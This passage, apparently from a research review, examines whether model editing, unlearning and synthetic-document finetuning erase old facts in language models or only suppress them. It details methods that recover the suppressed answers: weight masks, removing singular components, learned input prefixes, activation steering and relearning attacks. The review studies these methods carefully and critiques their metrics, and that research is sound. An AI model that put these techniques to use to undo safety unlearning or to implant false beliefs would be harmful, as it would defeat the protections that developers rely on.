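To explain these results, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention and MLP added to the score of each answer. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the MLP's contribution was 35 times its normal size (4.55 instead of 0.13), and attention's contributions jumped in the following layers. In Llama 3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, but attention's contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these peaks in both models and left most of the later MLP contributions near their original levels.

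On this account, the edit writes an unusually strong signal at the subject, which later attention layers pick up over everything else. The old fact stays in the MLPs but no longer reaches the output. This would also explain why related knowledge often doesn't change after an edit.

The measurements are consistent with this account but don't establish it. The mask acts on the edited matrix, where the strong signal starts, so it weakens everything that depends on that signal. Showing that attention does the suppressing would require leaving the edited matrix alone and reducing only the later attention. The evidence that the MLPs still hold the old fact is also indirect. The later MLPs contributed about as much to the new answers as to the original ones, whereas a layer that held only the old fact should favour the old answer.

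### Pruning without training

A mask for GPT-2 XL has about ten million settings, one per weight, and the researchers trained it on facts whose original answers they supplied, so it could easily have learned general tendencies. One of their simpler comparisons avoids this problem because it selects weights only by how much ROME changed them, without using any answers. When they set the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most to zero, the original answer became the more probable one for over 90% of the edits in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2.

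Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, needed even less information. Their method uses only the edited matrix, with no record of the old weights or of the edit. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here u and v are directions, and the singular values σ give each piece's strength. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it should show up among the strongest pieces. In GPT-2 XL the strongest piece was almost parallel to ROME's update (cosine similarity 0.98), but in Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20 and the edit was spread over several pieces.

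The researchers removed up to 15 of the largest pieces and checked 310 edits from 31 relations. The table gives results with all 15 removed.

| Model edited with ROME | Same next word as before the edit | New answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 25% |

With GPT-J and Llama 3, the method removed the new answer more often than it brought back the old one. The model also uses the largest components of a matrix for other tasks, so removing them may damage what it needs to produce the old answer. Failing to restore the old answer is therefore weak evidence that it is gone.

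In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) refined the method to undo some edits and keep others. They shrink individual entries within the pieces instead of deleting whole pieces. They made 100 edits with ROME in GPT-2 XL and reversed 50. On reworded prompts, the model's next word matched the unedited model's for 96% of the reversed facts, up from 21% before the reversal, and 74% of the remaining edits kept their output. The method did worse on Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit, where the match rose only from 26% to 50%.

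### A prefix that leaves the weights alone

All these methods alter the edited weights, so they may be undoing the edit instead of getting around it. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, changed only the input. Their method, MEMENTO, learns 16 vectors and places them before the question, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. Because the same 16 vectors precede every question, they can't contain the answer to each one. This rules out the simple copying that could explain some results on superficial editing.

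The researchers trained each prefix on 1,000 edited facts to make the model favour the original answer over the new one, match the unedited model's predictions and avoid changing its predictions on unrelated text. They tested the prefixes on 1,000 other edited facts, using three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. With a prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80% of the facts on average, compared with 73% for the mask method on the same tests. Prefixes trained on one editing method also worked on others, with match rates of 74% to 83%.

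Even a single vector reached 54% to 58% on models edited with MEMIT. A prefix of 16 ordinary text tokens averaged 49%. Finding the prefix requires access to the model's gradients, but anyone who can type a prompt can then use it.

The rank-one formula suggests how a prefix could bring the old fact back. The edit's effect on the output depends on how closely the current key matches the edited one, so a prefix that changes the key weakens the edit. Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced the edit's contribution by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. But the reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover. Weakening the edit evidently isn't enough, and something else in the network has to supply the old answer.

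Two further measurements support the same conclusion. With the prefix, the original answer became more probable through the later layers, much as it does in the unedited model. The second measurement was the cosine similarity between the last-layer hidden states of the edited and unedited models at the end of the prompt. It was 0.80, 0.68 and 0.66 in the three models without a prefix, and about 0.99 in all three when both versions received the same prefix. Giving both versions the prefix was sensible because any shared prefix changes the hidden states.

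### What would come back without a memory

Reversing an edit does not always recover a fact, because the unedited model may not have known it. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, unedited GPT-2 XL continued the prompt "Sal Mosca is incredible at" with the claim that Mosca, an American jazz pianist, is a great coach. An edit made the model write about singing opera instead, and reversing the edit restored the coaching claim. This is a perfect result by the study's measure, but the model recovered no knowledge about Mosca.

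The same problem affects any score that counts matches with the unedited model's top prediction. In the MEMENTO study, the unedited models expressed the correct fact in 35.8% of their continuations on average. If the 80% recovery rate comes from similar prompts, many of the matches must be on words that don't express the fact.

The mask study's main score has another weakness, because it only asks which of two answers is more probable. A model that knew nothing about a subject would often prefer the original answer by luck. If guesses are right with probability g and the model remembers a share s of the facts, the expected score R is

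R = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (R − g) / (1 − g)

If g is 50%, scores of 68% and 82% would correspond to remembering 36% and 64% of the facts. Holmov and colleagues also tested the ROME mask on ten relations it had not been trained on, where it scored 77% on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2. By the same calculation, the 59% score would correspond to remembering 18% of the facts.

The true value of g is unknown. It could exceed 50%, because the 1,700 test facts have only 204 different original answers, and an intervention could do well by favouring the common ones. In Llama 3.2, the test may also have compared two answers that the model would hardly ever give. The original answers had an average probability of about 0.002% before editing, and the new ones about 0.02% afterwards, though these low figures may partly reflect how the researchers split answers into tokens.

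In the MEMENTO study, Baser and colleagues added their prefixes to unedited models, and the share of continuations expressing the correct fact rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. The share that began with the reference answer, a stricter measure, rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. These models had not been edited, so a prefix can raise the share of correct answers without undoing any suppression.

There are at least three possibilities:

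- The prefix makes the model answer at once. A model may continue "Koke plays as" with a remark about the footballer's career, when the test wants his position. The larger gain on the strict count fits this explanation.
- The prefix helps the model recall facts that it has stored but doesn't normally produce.
- The prefix favours common answers for each type of question, such as "midfielder" for a footballer.

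The first two possibilities are compatible with the claim that an edited model still holds the old fact. Under the third, a prefix could "recover" facts that the model never knew. Testing the prefix on invented footballers would help to distinguish the third from the first two, because if the model calls most of them midfielders, the prefix is supplying a guess.

When Baser and colleagues applied masks to unedited models, recall usually fell, for example from 33.0% to between 26.5% and 28.9% in GPT-J. If a mask worked mainly by promoting common correct answers, it should have raised recall, so this is some evidence for Holmov and colleagues' interpretation. It isn't conclusive, because removing weights could also do enough damage to hide a small benefit.

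Some of the MEMENTO figures are also hard to reconcile. In unedited Llama 3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the strict count from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it changed how the continuation began for at least two prompts in five. Yet with this prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 84% of facts. Both can be true if the tests differed, for instance in the facts they used or in whether the unedited model also received the prefix. Until that is clear, the 80% average measures restored behaviour, not how many facts survived.

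Neither study includes a control model that never learned the old fact. Zhou's invented facts would make one possible. An experimenter could teach one model that the element of Myrorak is zoridium, withhold that link from another, and edit both to give a different element. The experimenter would then apply a mask or prefix trained on other facts to both models. If the old answer appeared in 70% of such cases in the first model and 25% in the second, only the 45-point difference would be evidence that the memory survived the edit.

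### Steering towards a forgotten answer

Researchers often build a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another. For the cake, this could mean subtracting the average for statements that give 450°F from the average for statements that give 350°F. That vector would contain the answer, so adding it might make a model output 350°F even if its training data never mentioned cakes.

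In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) steered a model with a vector that represents whom a question is about, but not the answer. To compute it, they took the model's activations on a question about Harry Potter and subtracted its average activations on versions with invented names, such as "Alex Ryden" for the hero. They added twice this vector near the end of the network as the model produced its first word.

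The steered models had undergone unlearning, so there was no new answer to compete with the old one. For each of 25 questions, 500 short answers were sampled with steering and 500 without, and the most frequent word from the correct answer was counted in each set. The steering score in the table is the chance that a steered question has a higher count than an unsteered one, with 0.5 meaning no effect. The results are for Harry Potter in Llama 3 8B.

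| Unlearning method | Overlap with correct answers, no steering | Steering score | Answer-word frequency with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0.42 | 0.437 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| DPO | 0.000 | 0.72 | 0.076 |
| NPO | 0.112 | 0.93 | 0.493 |
| RMU | 0.063 | 0.90 | 0.444 |

On the overlap measure, the NPO and RMU models had forgotten nothing, so their high scores don't show recovery. DPO, which trains the model to prefer other text to text about Harry Potter, gives a better test because the model's overlap with correct answers fell to zero. Steering then brought some answer words back, which is modest evidence of suppression, though there were far fewer than the unmodified model produced.

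Steering recovered nothing after gradient ascent. This doesn't establish erasure either, because the model's activations kept much of their earlier structure. Peleg and colleagues measured that structure by checking whether the difference vectors for many questions about a subject point in similar directions. In ten models, the vectors were more closely aligned for Harry Potter than for invented authors that no model could know. The Harry Potter vectors in Llama 3 were about as closely aligned after gradient ascent as before.

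This measure, which the researchers call activation fragmentation, isn't a simple test of whether an answer can be recovered. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, steering worked better where one measure of the vectors' spread was higher (a correlation of 0.48). Prompting with examples of related questions and answers worked worse where another measure of spread was higher (−0.51). The researchers suggest that different attacks exploit different features of the activations, but they haven't tested this. They used the invented authors only to study the geometry, so it is also unclear how many answer words steering would produce for facts a model never learned.

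### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Most of this evidence concerns locate-and-edit methods. It suggests that these methods usually suppress old answers, but it doesn't show that SDF does. ROME and MEMIT rely on a strong signal from one or a few edited matrices, which gives a mask or a prefix a common target. SDF uses ordinary training on varied documents and may leave no such target.

No published experiment appears to have steered an SDF model back to its original fact. In the nearest work, which is about the new facts, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models trained on five false facts, including the cake claims and the Kansas vote, and found that their activations were biased towards the implanted information. Subtracting this bias might weaken the new answer. But the bias is the difference between the trained model's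 activations and the original model's, so subtracting it could bring back information that the trained model had lost.

A steering vector learned from other facts would avoid this. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probes already provide one, a direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. An experimenter could move the cake model's activations along that direction and ask for the baking temperature. If the model then answered 350°F and gave advice and budgets consistent with it, the original answer would still be in the network.

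The 24 facts in that study would also allow a test like MEMENTO's. Researchers could train a single prefix on the SDF models for most of the facts, then try it on a model for a fact left out of the prefix's training. The five facts about events after the knowledge cutoff could serve as a control, since the model has no memory of the true outcomes to recover. If the prefix produced those outcomes as often as it produced 350°F, its success would reflect good guesses rather than recovered memories.

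A strong enough prefix could make a model repeat a figure that it still stores but no longer treats as true. An experimenter who recovers the old fact should therefore train a second prefix, with the same length and effort, to make models answer with common misconceptions. If the two prefixes work equally well, the return of 350°F shows that the model can be made to say something it treats as false. If the original fact comes back much more readily than the misconceptions, and the model also uses it in related tasks, suppression is the better explanation.

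## How fast the old fact is relearned

Another way to look for an old answer is to train the model a little more. A network that still holds part of a fact may need less training to produce it than one that never learned it.

The idea comes from research on human memory. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), studied forgetting by memorising lists of syllables, letting time pass and memorising the same lists again. Relearning usually took less time than the first learning, even when he could no longer recite the list. Psychologists call this difference savings:

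savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

A list that took 20 minutes to learn at first and 15 minutes to relearn a month later has savings of 25%, although a recall test might have scored it as forgotten.

Measuring savings in a language model requires a different baseline, because nobody knows how much pretraining it took to teach the model 350°F. Researchers can use a matched fact that the model never learned. If the cake model needs three updates (adjustments of its weights) to answer 350°F again and a matched new fact needs four, the savings are also 25%. Savings are evidence that some trace of the old fact remains, whether or not the model still treats it as true.

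### What the extra training contains

How to interpret the old answer's return depends on whether the training text could have taught it.

| Training text | Example for the cake | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | "Cakes bake at 350°F" | The text supplies the answer, so only the speed is informative, and only next to a never-learned reference |
| Other facts from the overwritten set | The true result of the Kansas vote | If 350°F returns and the model couldn't have guessed it, the network still held it |
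| Unrelated text | Web pages that don't mention baking | A return is again evidence of a stored answer, but no return is weak evidence of loss |

### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced a test of unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tuned an unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to have lost, then tested it on the rest. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that fine-tuning should make the model try to answer. If the facts are independent and the information is gone, accuracy on the held-out facts should stay low.

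Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original one after the same retraining:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model / held-out accuracy of the original model

For three sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88%. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery, even when it badly damaged the model's other knowledge. One of the methods, Random Incorrect Answer, trains the model on every wrong option of a multiple-choice question. This resembles overwriting, except that no single new fact takes the old one's place.

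The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model gets 60% right on questions with four options. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the unlearned model gets 52.8% right. Guessing alone would get 25%, so the unlearned model scores 27.8 points above chance and the original scores 35, which lowers the recovery rate to 79%. That would still be strong evidence that most of the information had survived.

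A fourth set of facts, which paired names with random birthdays, gave the opposite result. The researchers had taught the model these facts by fine-tuning. The first version of the set contained duplicate names with different birthdays. Roger later reported that after they fixed this, retraining recovered none of the unlearned birthdays, which shows that the test can come out negative.

Facts learned by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. A model may also be able to reconstruct a pretrained fact from related facts, as with Harry Potter's house and school, but have no related facts from which to infer a random birthday.

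### Three learning histories

Zhou measured savings for individual invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. The facts cover six relations, each with eight possible answers, and each answer is shared by 12 names. Zhou used Qwen2.5-1.5B and left out any fact whose answer the model already ranked first. The final comparison used 192 facts that had not been used to choose the settings.

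Zhou trained three versions of the model. LEARNED learns the correct statement, CONTROL never sees the name and the answer linked, and WRONG learns that Myrorak's element is queltrium. Zhou included WRONG to test whether practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element speeds up later learning, regardless of which answer was practiced.

Zhou then trained all the versions on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 steps, LEARNED was only about 0.4 nats ahead of CONTROL on the correct answer. This was the deepest forgetting Zhou could reach without ruining the model. Zhou then taught each version the correct answer with two sentences and tested it on differently worded prompts.

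If L(u) is the log-odds of the correct answer after u updates, the gain is

g(u) = L(u) − L(0)

Savings are the average gain for one history minus the average gain for another, with each average taken across the results after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Each gain is measured from L(0), the value before any updates, to remove any head start a version has.

| Comparison | Mean savings (nats) |
|---|---|
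| LEARNED over CONTROL, main experiment | 0.177 |
| LEARNED over CONTROL, repeated with all three histories | 0.170 |
| WRONG over CONTROL | −0.002 |
| LEARNED over WRONG | 0.171 |

The main result held in all three training runs. Relearning multiplied the odds of the correct answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large in LEARNED as in CONTROL (e^0.177 ≈ 1.19). A factor of 1.19 would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%. The effect is small, but WRONG showed no advantage, which suggests that the effect comes from the particular link between Myrorak and zoridium.

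Zhou also converted the savings into updates. A separate group of facts that the model had never seen took a median of 3.7 to 4 updates to reach a probability of 90%. LEARNED reached that level about 0.69 updates sooner than CONTROL, which is about 18% of the updates needed to learn a fact from scratch. This figure is less reliable than the savings in nats because Zhou tested the models after two and four updates but not after three, so a difference of less than one update depends on interpolation.

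The remaining head start of 0.4 nats is more than twice the savings, so if facts that start higher also rise faster, the savings might reflect only the starting point. Zhou checked this by comparing facts at matched starting levels, and the savings estimates rose to between 0.22 and 0.26 nats.

Even so, the gain measure fails when the model can still produce the answer. Before the stream of new facts began, the measured savings for LEARNED were −4.89 nats, because LEARNED had almost no room to improve while CONTROL had to learn the answers from scratch. A negative score can therefore mean that the memory is intact.

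### A competing answer

Besides using invented facts, Zhou's experiment differs from the cake example in that the forgetting was only partial and the training that caused it never gave Myrorak a different element. When a fact is overwritten, the new answer competes directly with the old one, which changes how fast the model relearns the old answer.

The WRONG history isolates the effect. When Zhou adjusted for starting levels, WRONG gained slightly less than CONTROL in all three runs. It also reached 90% later, with a delay of about 5% of the training needed to learn from scratch, though two of the three runs were also compatible with no delay. Neither version had ever learned the correct answer, so the delay can't mean that WRONG had lost it.

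Suppose a model learned 350°F, was then trained on 450°F, and needs five updates to relearn 350°F. A second model, which learned 450°F without ever learning 350°F, needs six. Having once known 350°F therefore saved the first model one update in six. A researcher who compared the first model's five updates only with the four it needs for a matched new fact might conclude that nothing of the old fact remains. The new fact takes fewer updates because it has no competing answer to replace.

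A test of overwriting needs that second model as a reference. With Zhou's materials, an experimenter could teach one version zoridium and then queltrium, teach another only queltrium, and then compare how fast the two learn zoridium.

### A trace of facts the model no longer gives

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for surviving memory without measuring relearning. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, starting each time from the weights left by the previous fact. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. In one condition, they taught each fact by repeating a single statement in two formats. In another, they used 24 varied examples.

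After learning the last fact, models trained on repeated statements answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. A second experiment showed that this difference depended on how the researchers taught the later facts. When they used repeated statements, accuracy on an earlier fact was 8% to 9%, regardless of how the model had learned it. With varied examples, it was 44% to 48%. So failure to answer is a poor guide to how well the model first learned the fact.

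The researchers also tracked the log-probability of one sentence stating each fact, on a scale where 0 is its value in the original model and 1 is its value just after the model learned the fact. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact, but the sentence kept a median of 69% of its gain in log-probability. Of 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact taught later. This is what one would expect if newer facts were interfering with older ones that the network still held.

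O'Neill and colleagues note that they measured only one sentence per fact and didn't show that the model could recover the answers. Another weakness of the scale is that all the facts came in the same two formats. Later training could make any sentence in those formats more probable, including sentences about facts the model never learned. Scoring those sentences would show how much of the 69% comes from the facts themselves.

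### Finding savings in particular layers

Savings can also come from something more general than the lost material. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, studied this in speech recognition models to compare them with children who lose their first language after international adoption. They trained models on one language, such as German, then switched abruptly to another, such as French. After 4,000 updates on French, accuracy on German was 25.9%. A model that received scrambled audio scored 25.4%, so the German speech no longer helped.

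When taught German again, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French. Learning any earlier language might have helped, but the English comparison shows that this accounts for only a small part of the advantage.

Plantinga and colleagues then swapped groups of layers between the models that had once been trained on German and those trained only on French. They briefly retrained the joins so the swapped layers would work with the rest, then measured relearning again. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. Low-level sound processing therefore accounted for most of the faster relearning, and the German words and grammar may have been gone.

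Relearning 350°F quickly could likewise reflect general familiarity with recipes. To help test this, an experimenter could move the middle-layer MLPs, where Meng and colleagues located factual recall, from the cake model into a model that never learned 350°F. If the second model then learned 350°F faster than it would have with its own layers, that would suggest the moved layers held something about the fact, though the two models would need to match closely in everything else they had learned.

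### When step counts mislead

Researchers sometimes report only how many steps it takes to bring an answer back. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a four-layer transformer to complete an inserted sentence containing a secret, then edited different parts of the model to stop the completion. They retrained each edited model on the secret until the secret's probability passed 90%.

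| Part edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Attention's value matrix | 1 |
| Feedforward block (MLP) | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns after one training step was never removed. Their probe supports this conclusion, since it still detected signs of the secret in the edited model, but their step counts don't. The unedited model had nothing to relearn, because it already completed the secret with a probability of almost 1, yet its count was two steps. A difference of about one step between the edits therefore means little.

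The table also lacks a model that never learned the secret. A small network may need only a few steps to learn any short string. Relearning the old secret in two or three steps would be much faster than learning a new one if the new one took 50 steps, but no faster if it also took two or three.

During 50 steps of training on unrelated text, by contrast, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% in the edited model and below 1.6% in a randomly initialised one. A researcher who ran only this test might have thought the secret was gone.

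### Recovery through shared wording

Text on another subject can sometimes bring an answer back if its sentences have the right form. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied a Llama 2 model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. They tested whether it could again give the full name of an author from a birthplace and birth date. Before the test, they retrained it on one of two sets of questions:

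- Other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born.
- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test.

Retraining the model on similarly worded questions about different authors brought back some of the forgotten names, even though those questions contained none of them. It restored more names than retraining on questions about the forgotten authors themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored names within a few updates, while those about the forgotten authors restored none.

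To explain this, Yoon and colleagues separated each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is …") and the name. Unlearning reduced the template's probability much faster than the name's. Retraining on similar sentences restored the template, and the name came back with it. A model is very unlikely to guess an invented author's full name, so this is good evidence that the names were still in the network.

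Deeb and Roger found that training a model on subjects such as chemistry restored knowledge of business that the model had unlearned. The two sets of questions had little content in common, but they may have had the same layout, which might explain this result too.

A higher test score can also reflect a change in wording rather than recovery of the fact. An earlier benchmark had found that training on text close to the forgotten topic restored the most, but its larger training sets had also given the models more updates. When the researchers equalised the number of updates, filler text beginning "Lorem ipsum" restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about him did. The score measured word overlap with the original model's answer, so some of the increase could come from a return to ordinary phrasing, with the facts still missing.

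Yoon and colleagues also tried unlearning with paraphrased questions, so that the method couldn't succeed by suppressing a single template. After 50 steps, the similarly worded questions no longer brought the names back. This doesn't establish that the names were erased, because the test didn't cover other ways of recovering them.

In the cake example, a fair version of this test would use true sentences of the same form about other foods, except those that bake at 350°F. Including them would make that temperature more probable regardless of what the model retained about cakes.

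### What happens as an edit wears off

Developers often fine-tune an edited model for another purpose, which amounts to an accidental relearning test. If the edit only blocked the old answer and fine-tuning weakens the block, the old answer might return.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated text. Facts from pretraining were much more durable than most edits. Accuracy on a comparison set of 100 unedited facts fell to about 80% after editing and stayed there through four kinds of fine-tuning. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT were the least durable in three of the four. ROME had given its new answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the pretrained facts, so an answer's probability is a poor guide to how long it will last.

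The original answers rarely returned as the new ones faded. The table tracks the model's answer to the prompt "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" after an edit changed it from Microsoft to Apple. An epoch is one pass through the training text.

| Stage | Most probable next words |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4% |
| 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning | Apple 30%, Intel 18% |
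| 0.8 epochs | Intel 18%, Apple 13% |
| 1.6 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 21% |
| 2 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 15% |

Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME is good at erasing the old knowledge. That conclusion is too strong, because Youssef and colleagues reversed most ROME edits in the same model. Fine-tuning may weaken an edit enough that the model stops giving the new answer, while what remains of the edit still suppresses the old one.

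*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Most edits decayed, and AlphaEdit's usually decayed more than MEMIT's. Here too, a third answer often replaced both the edit and the original. For example, an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. But sometimes the original answer returned. A programme's country, which had been edited from India to Poland, went back to India after fine-tuning.

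The CounterFact scores give some idea of how often the old answer overtakes the new one, because an edit counts as successful when the new answer is more probable than the original. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, light fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 99% to 52%. A model with no bias toward either answer would score about 50%, so this is only weak evidence that the old answers returned. With 10,000 edits, the rate fell from 87% to 38%. The original answer was then more probable than the new one for 62% of the facts, which is harder to explain unless some bias toward the original survived, though a third answer may have been more probable than both.

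*RESTOR* (2025) trained models on false facts about 50 entities, then used unlearning to try to remove the effect of that training. Methods such as gradient ascent were good at removing the false facts but poor at restoring the original ones. The false training might have destroyed the original facts, or the unlearning might have suppressed them along with the false ones. Retraining on some of the original facts and testing the others would help distinguish these explanations.

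If 450°F has replaced 350°F, it should survive ordinary fine-tuning about as well as facts learned in pretraining do. If it fades, it never fully replaced 350°F, whatever temperature the model gives instead. To test whether the cake model still stores 350°F, an experimenter could take a second model that learned 450°F but never 350°F, and fine-tune both on text that doesn't mention baking. If only the cake model then answers 350°F, that would suggest it kept the old fact, but if both do, the reason is more likely that 350°F is a common oven temperature.

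## Controlled models whose stored knowledge is known

Researchers who train small models from scratch on data they wrote can train a comparison model that never learned a given fact, which isn't available for widely known facts. Because they know what each model learned, they can check the tests as well as the models. A test is wrong if it indicates that knowledge is gone from a network that still uses it.

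Some researchers write a model's knowledge directly into its weights. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights, to build models with chosen capabilities before fine-tuning them. In most of the work below, researchers instead train models on artificial data.

### Two timescales of forgetting

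Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar that builds each sequence from a single symbol. Rules expand the symbol into an ordered pair, then expand each member of that pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol has six possible expansions, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the starting symbol.

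The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on a million batches of these sequences. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. During this second stage they measured three things:

- **Use.** How many of the rules in the model's own sequences were deleted ones.
- **Representation.** How similar the model's final hidden vectors were when a deleted expansion took the place of a permitted synonym earlier in the sequence. A similarity near 1 means the model still treats the two as the same symbol.
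- **Prediction.** How well the model predicted a permitted ending when the rest of the sequence used deleted rules.

The share of deleted rules among those the model used fell quickly from half to almost none, starting at the level nearest the tokens. The representations and the model's ability to predict from deleted rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps before declining together.

In the cake example, the equivalent would be a model that no longer recommends 350°F but still reads a recipe with that temperature as an ordinary cake recipe. This behavior is compatible with replacement, because a model can interpret the old answer without treating it as true.

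### Why the learning rate matters

The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each weight update. With Adam, the optimiser used here, a weight moves by roughly η at each step however large the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pushing the same way, the weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, many cancel out and it travels about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore

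steady push: t ∝ 1/η

random drift: t ∝ 1/η²

Luo and colleagues trained models at three learning rates spanning a tenfold range. The time until facts were suppressed followed the formula for a steady push, while the time until the representations were lost followed the formula for random drift.

Suppose a model stops using a rule after 1,000 steps and loses its representation of the rule after 1 million. At a learning rate ten times smaller, it would stop using the rule after 10,000 steps and lose the representation after 100 million. Losing the representation would then take 10,000 times as long as suppressing the rule, rather than 1,000 times as long.

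If training stops once the new answer is in place, the random drift in the weights is about η√(1/η), or √η, so a learning rate ten times smaller reduces the drift by a factor of about 3.2. If the cake model behaves like the grammar model, fine-tuning it on 450°F at a low learning rate should preserve more of 350°F than fine-tuning at a high rate that ends with the same answers.

A further experiment supports the drift explanation. The researchers changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token whose score was more than 8 nats below the highest score. This removed the pressure to further suppress rules that were already suppressed. Use of the deleted rules levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

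Two common ways of restraining the weights had opposite effects on the representations, and neither changed how fast the model stopped using the rules:

- Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is its strength. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this was shorter than the natural drift time, the representations disappeared on the shorter schedule.
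- A pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the loss. When it was strong enough, the representations survived the whole run, although the model still hardly used the deleted rules.

Whether an old fact survives can thus depend on a setting unrelated to the fact. Many researchers, including Nutter and colleagues, apply SDF through a LoRA adapter, a compact update added to fixed pretrained weights. Weight decay on the adapter shrinks this update, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained state and would tend to preserve the old answer.

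### Checking two tests against the grammar

Since the researchers could see when the representations disappeared, their other experiments show how well prompting and relearning detect them.

The prompting test gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, which included deleted rules, and had it write the rest. The model used almost only permitted rules in the second half, even though its representations of the deleted rules were intact.

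Much later in training, deleted rules became more common again where the two halves join. By then the model could no longer interpret a first half containing deleted rules, so the second halves it generated often didn't fit, and some mismatches happened to form a deleted rule. An occasional 350°F from a badly damaged cake model could likewise be an accident.

For the relearning test, the researchers trained fine-tuned models on the full grammar again and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of those used. They compared this with a network trained from random weights. The results come from a single run:

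- After suppression but before the representations decayed, the model relearned the upper three levels faster than the fresh network learned them. The advantage was greatest at the top.
- The model was slower than the fresh network at the lowest level, wherever relearning started. A fresh network learns these rules within very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression.
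- After the representations had gone, only the top level still showed an advantage.

Relearning time also began to rise while the representations were still intact, because continued training made the deleted rules less and less probable. Slow relearning can therefore mean that an old answer is deeply suppressed rather than lost, as was the case at the lowest level of this grammar.

### Forgetting a language

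Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then trained it on English alone. It stopped writing French well within 100 steps.

To test whether the model could still process French, the researchers compared its hidden vectors for ordinary sentences with those for scrambled versions of the same sentences. If the two sets of vectors are nearly the same, the model has lost much of its ability to process the language. For French, their similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps, and French context then became less useful for predicting English.

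They also included a model pretrained only on English as a reference that had never learned French. After 100 steps of English-only training, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately when they trained it on both languages again. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training as the reference model, so on this test its French was close to erased.

English and Turkish showed a similar pattern. Code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to use one style of indentation or text formatting, showed the separation only in some cases. The gap was also far smaller for French than for the grammar, so the grammar's step counts are a poor guide to how long a fact lasts in a large model.

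### Clauses that can be read from the weights

In the grammar experiments, researchers used activations to infer what knowledge the model stored. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used networks simple enough for researchers to inspect the weights directly.

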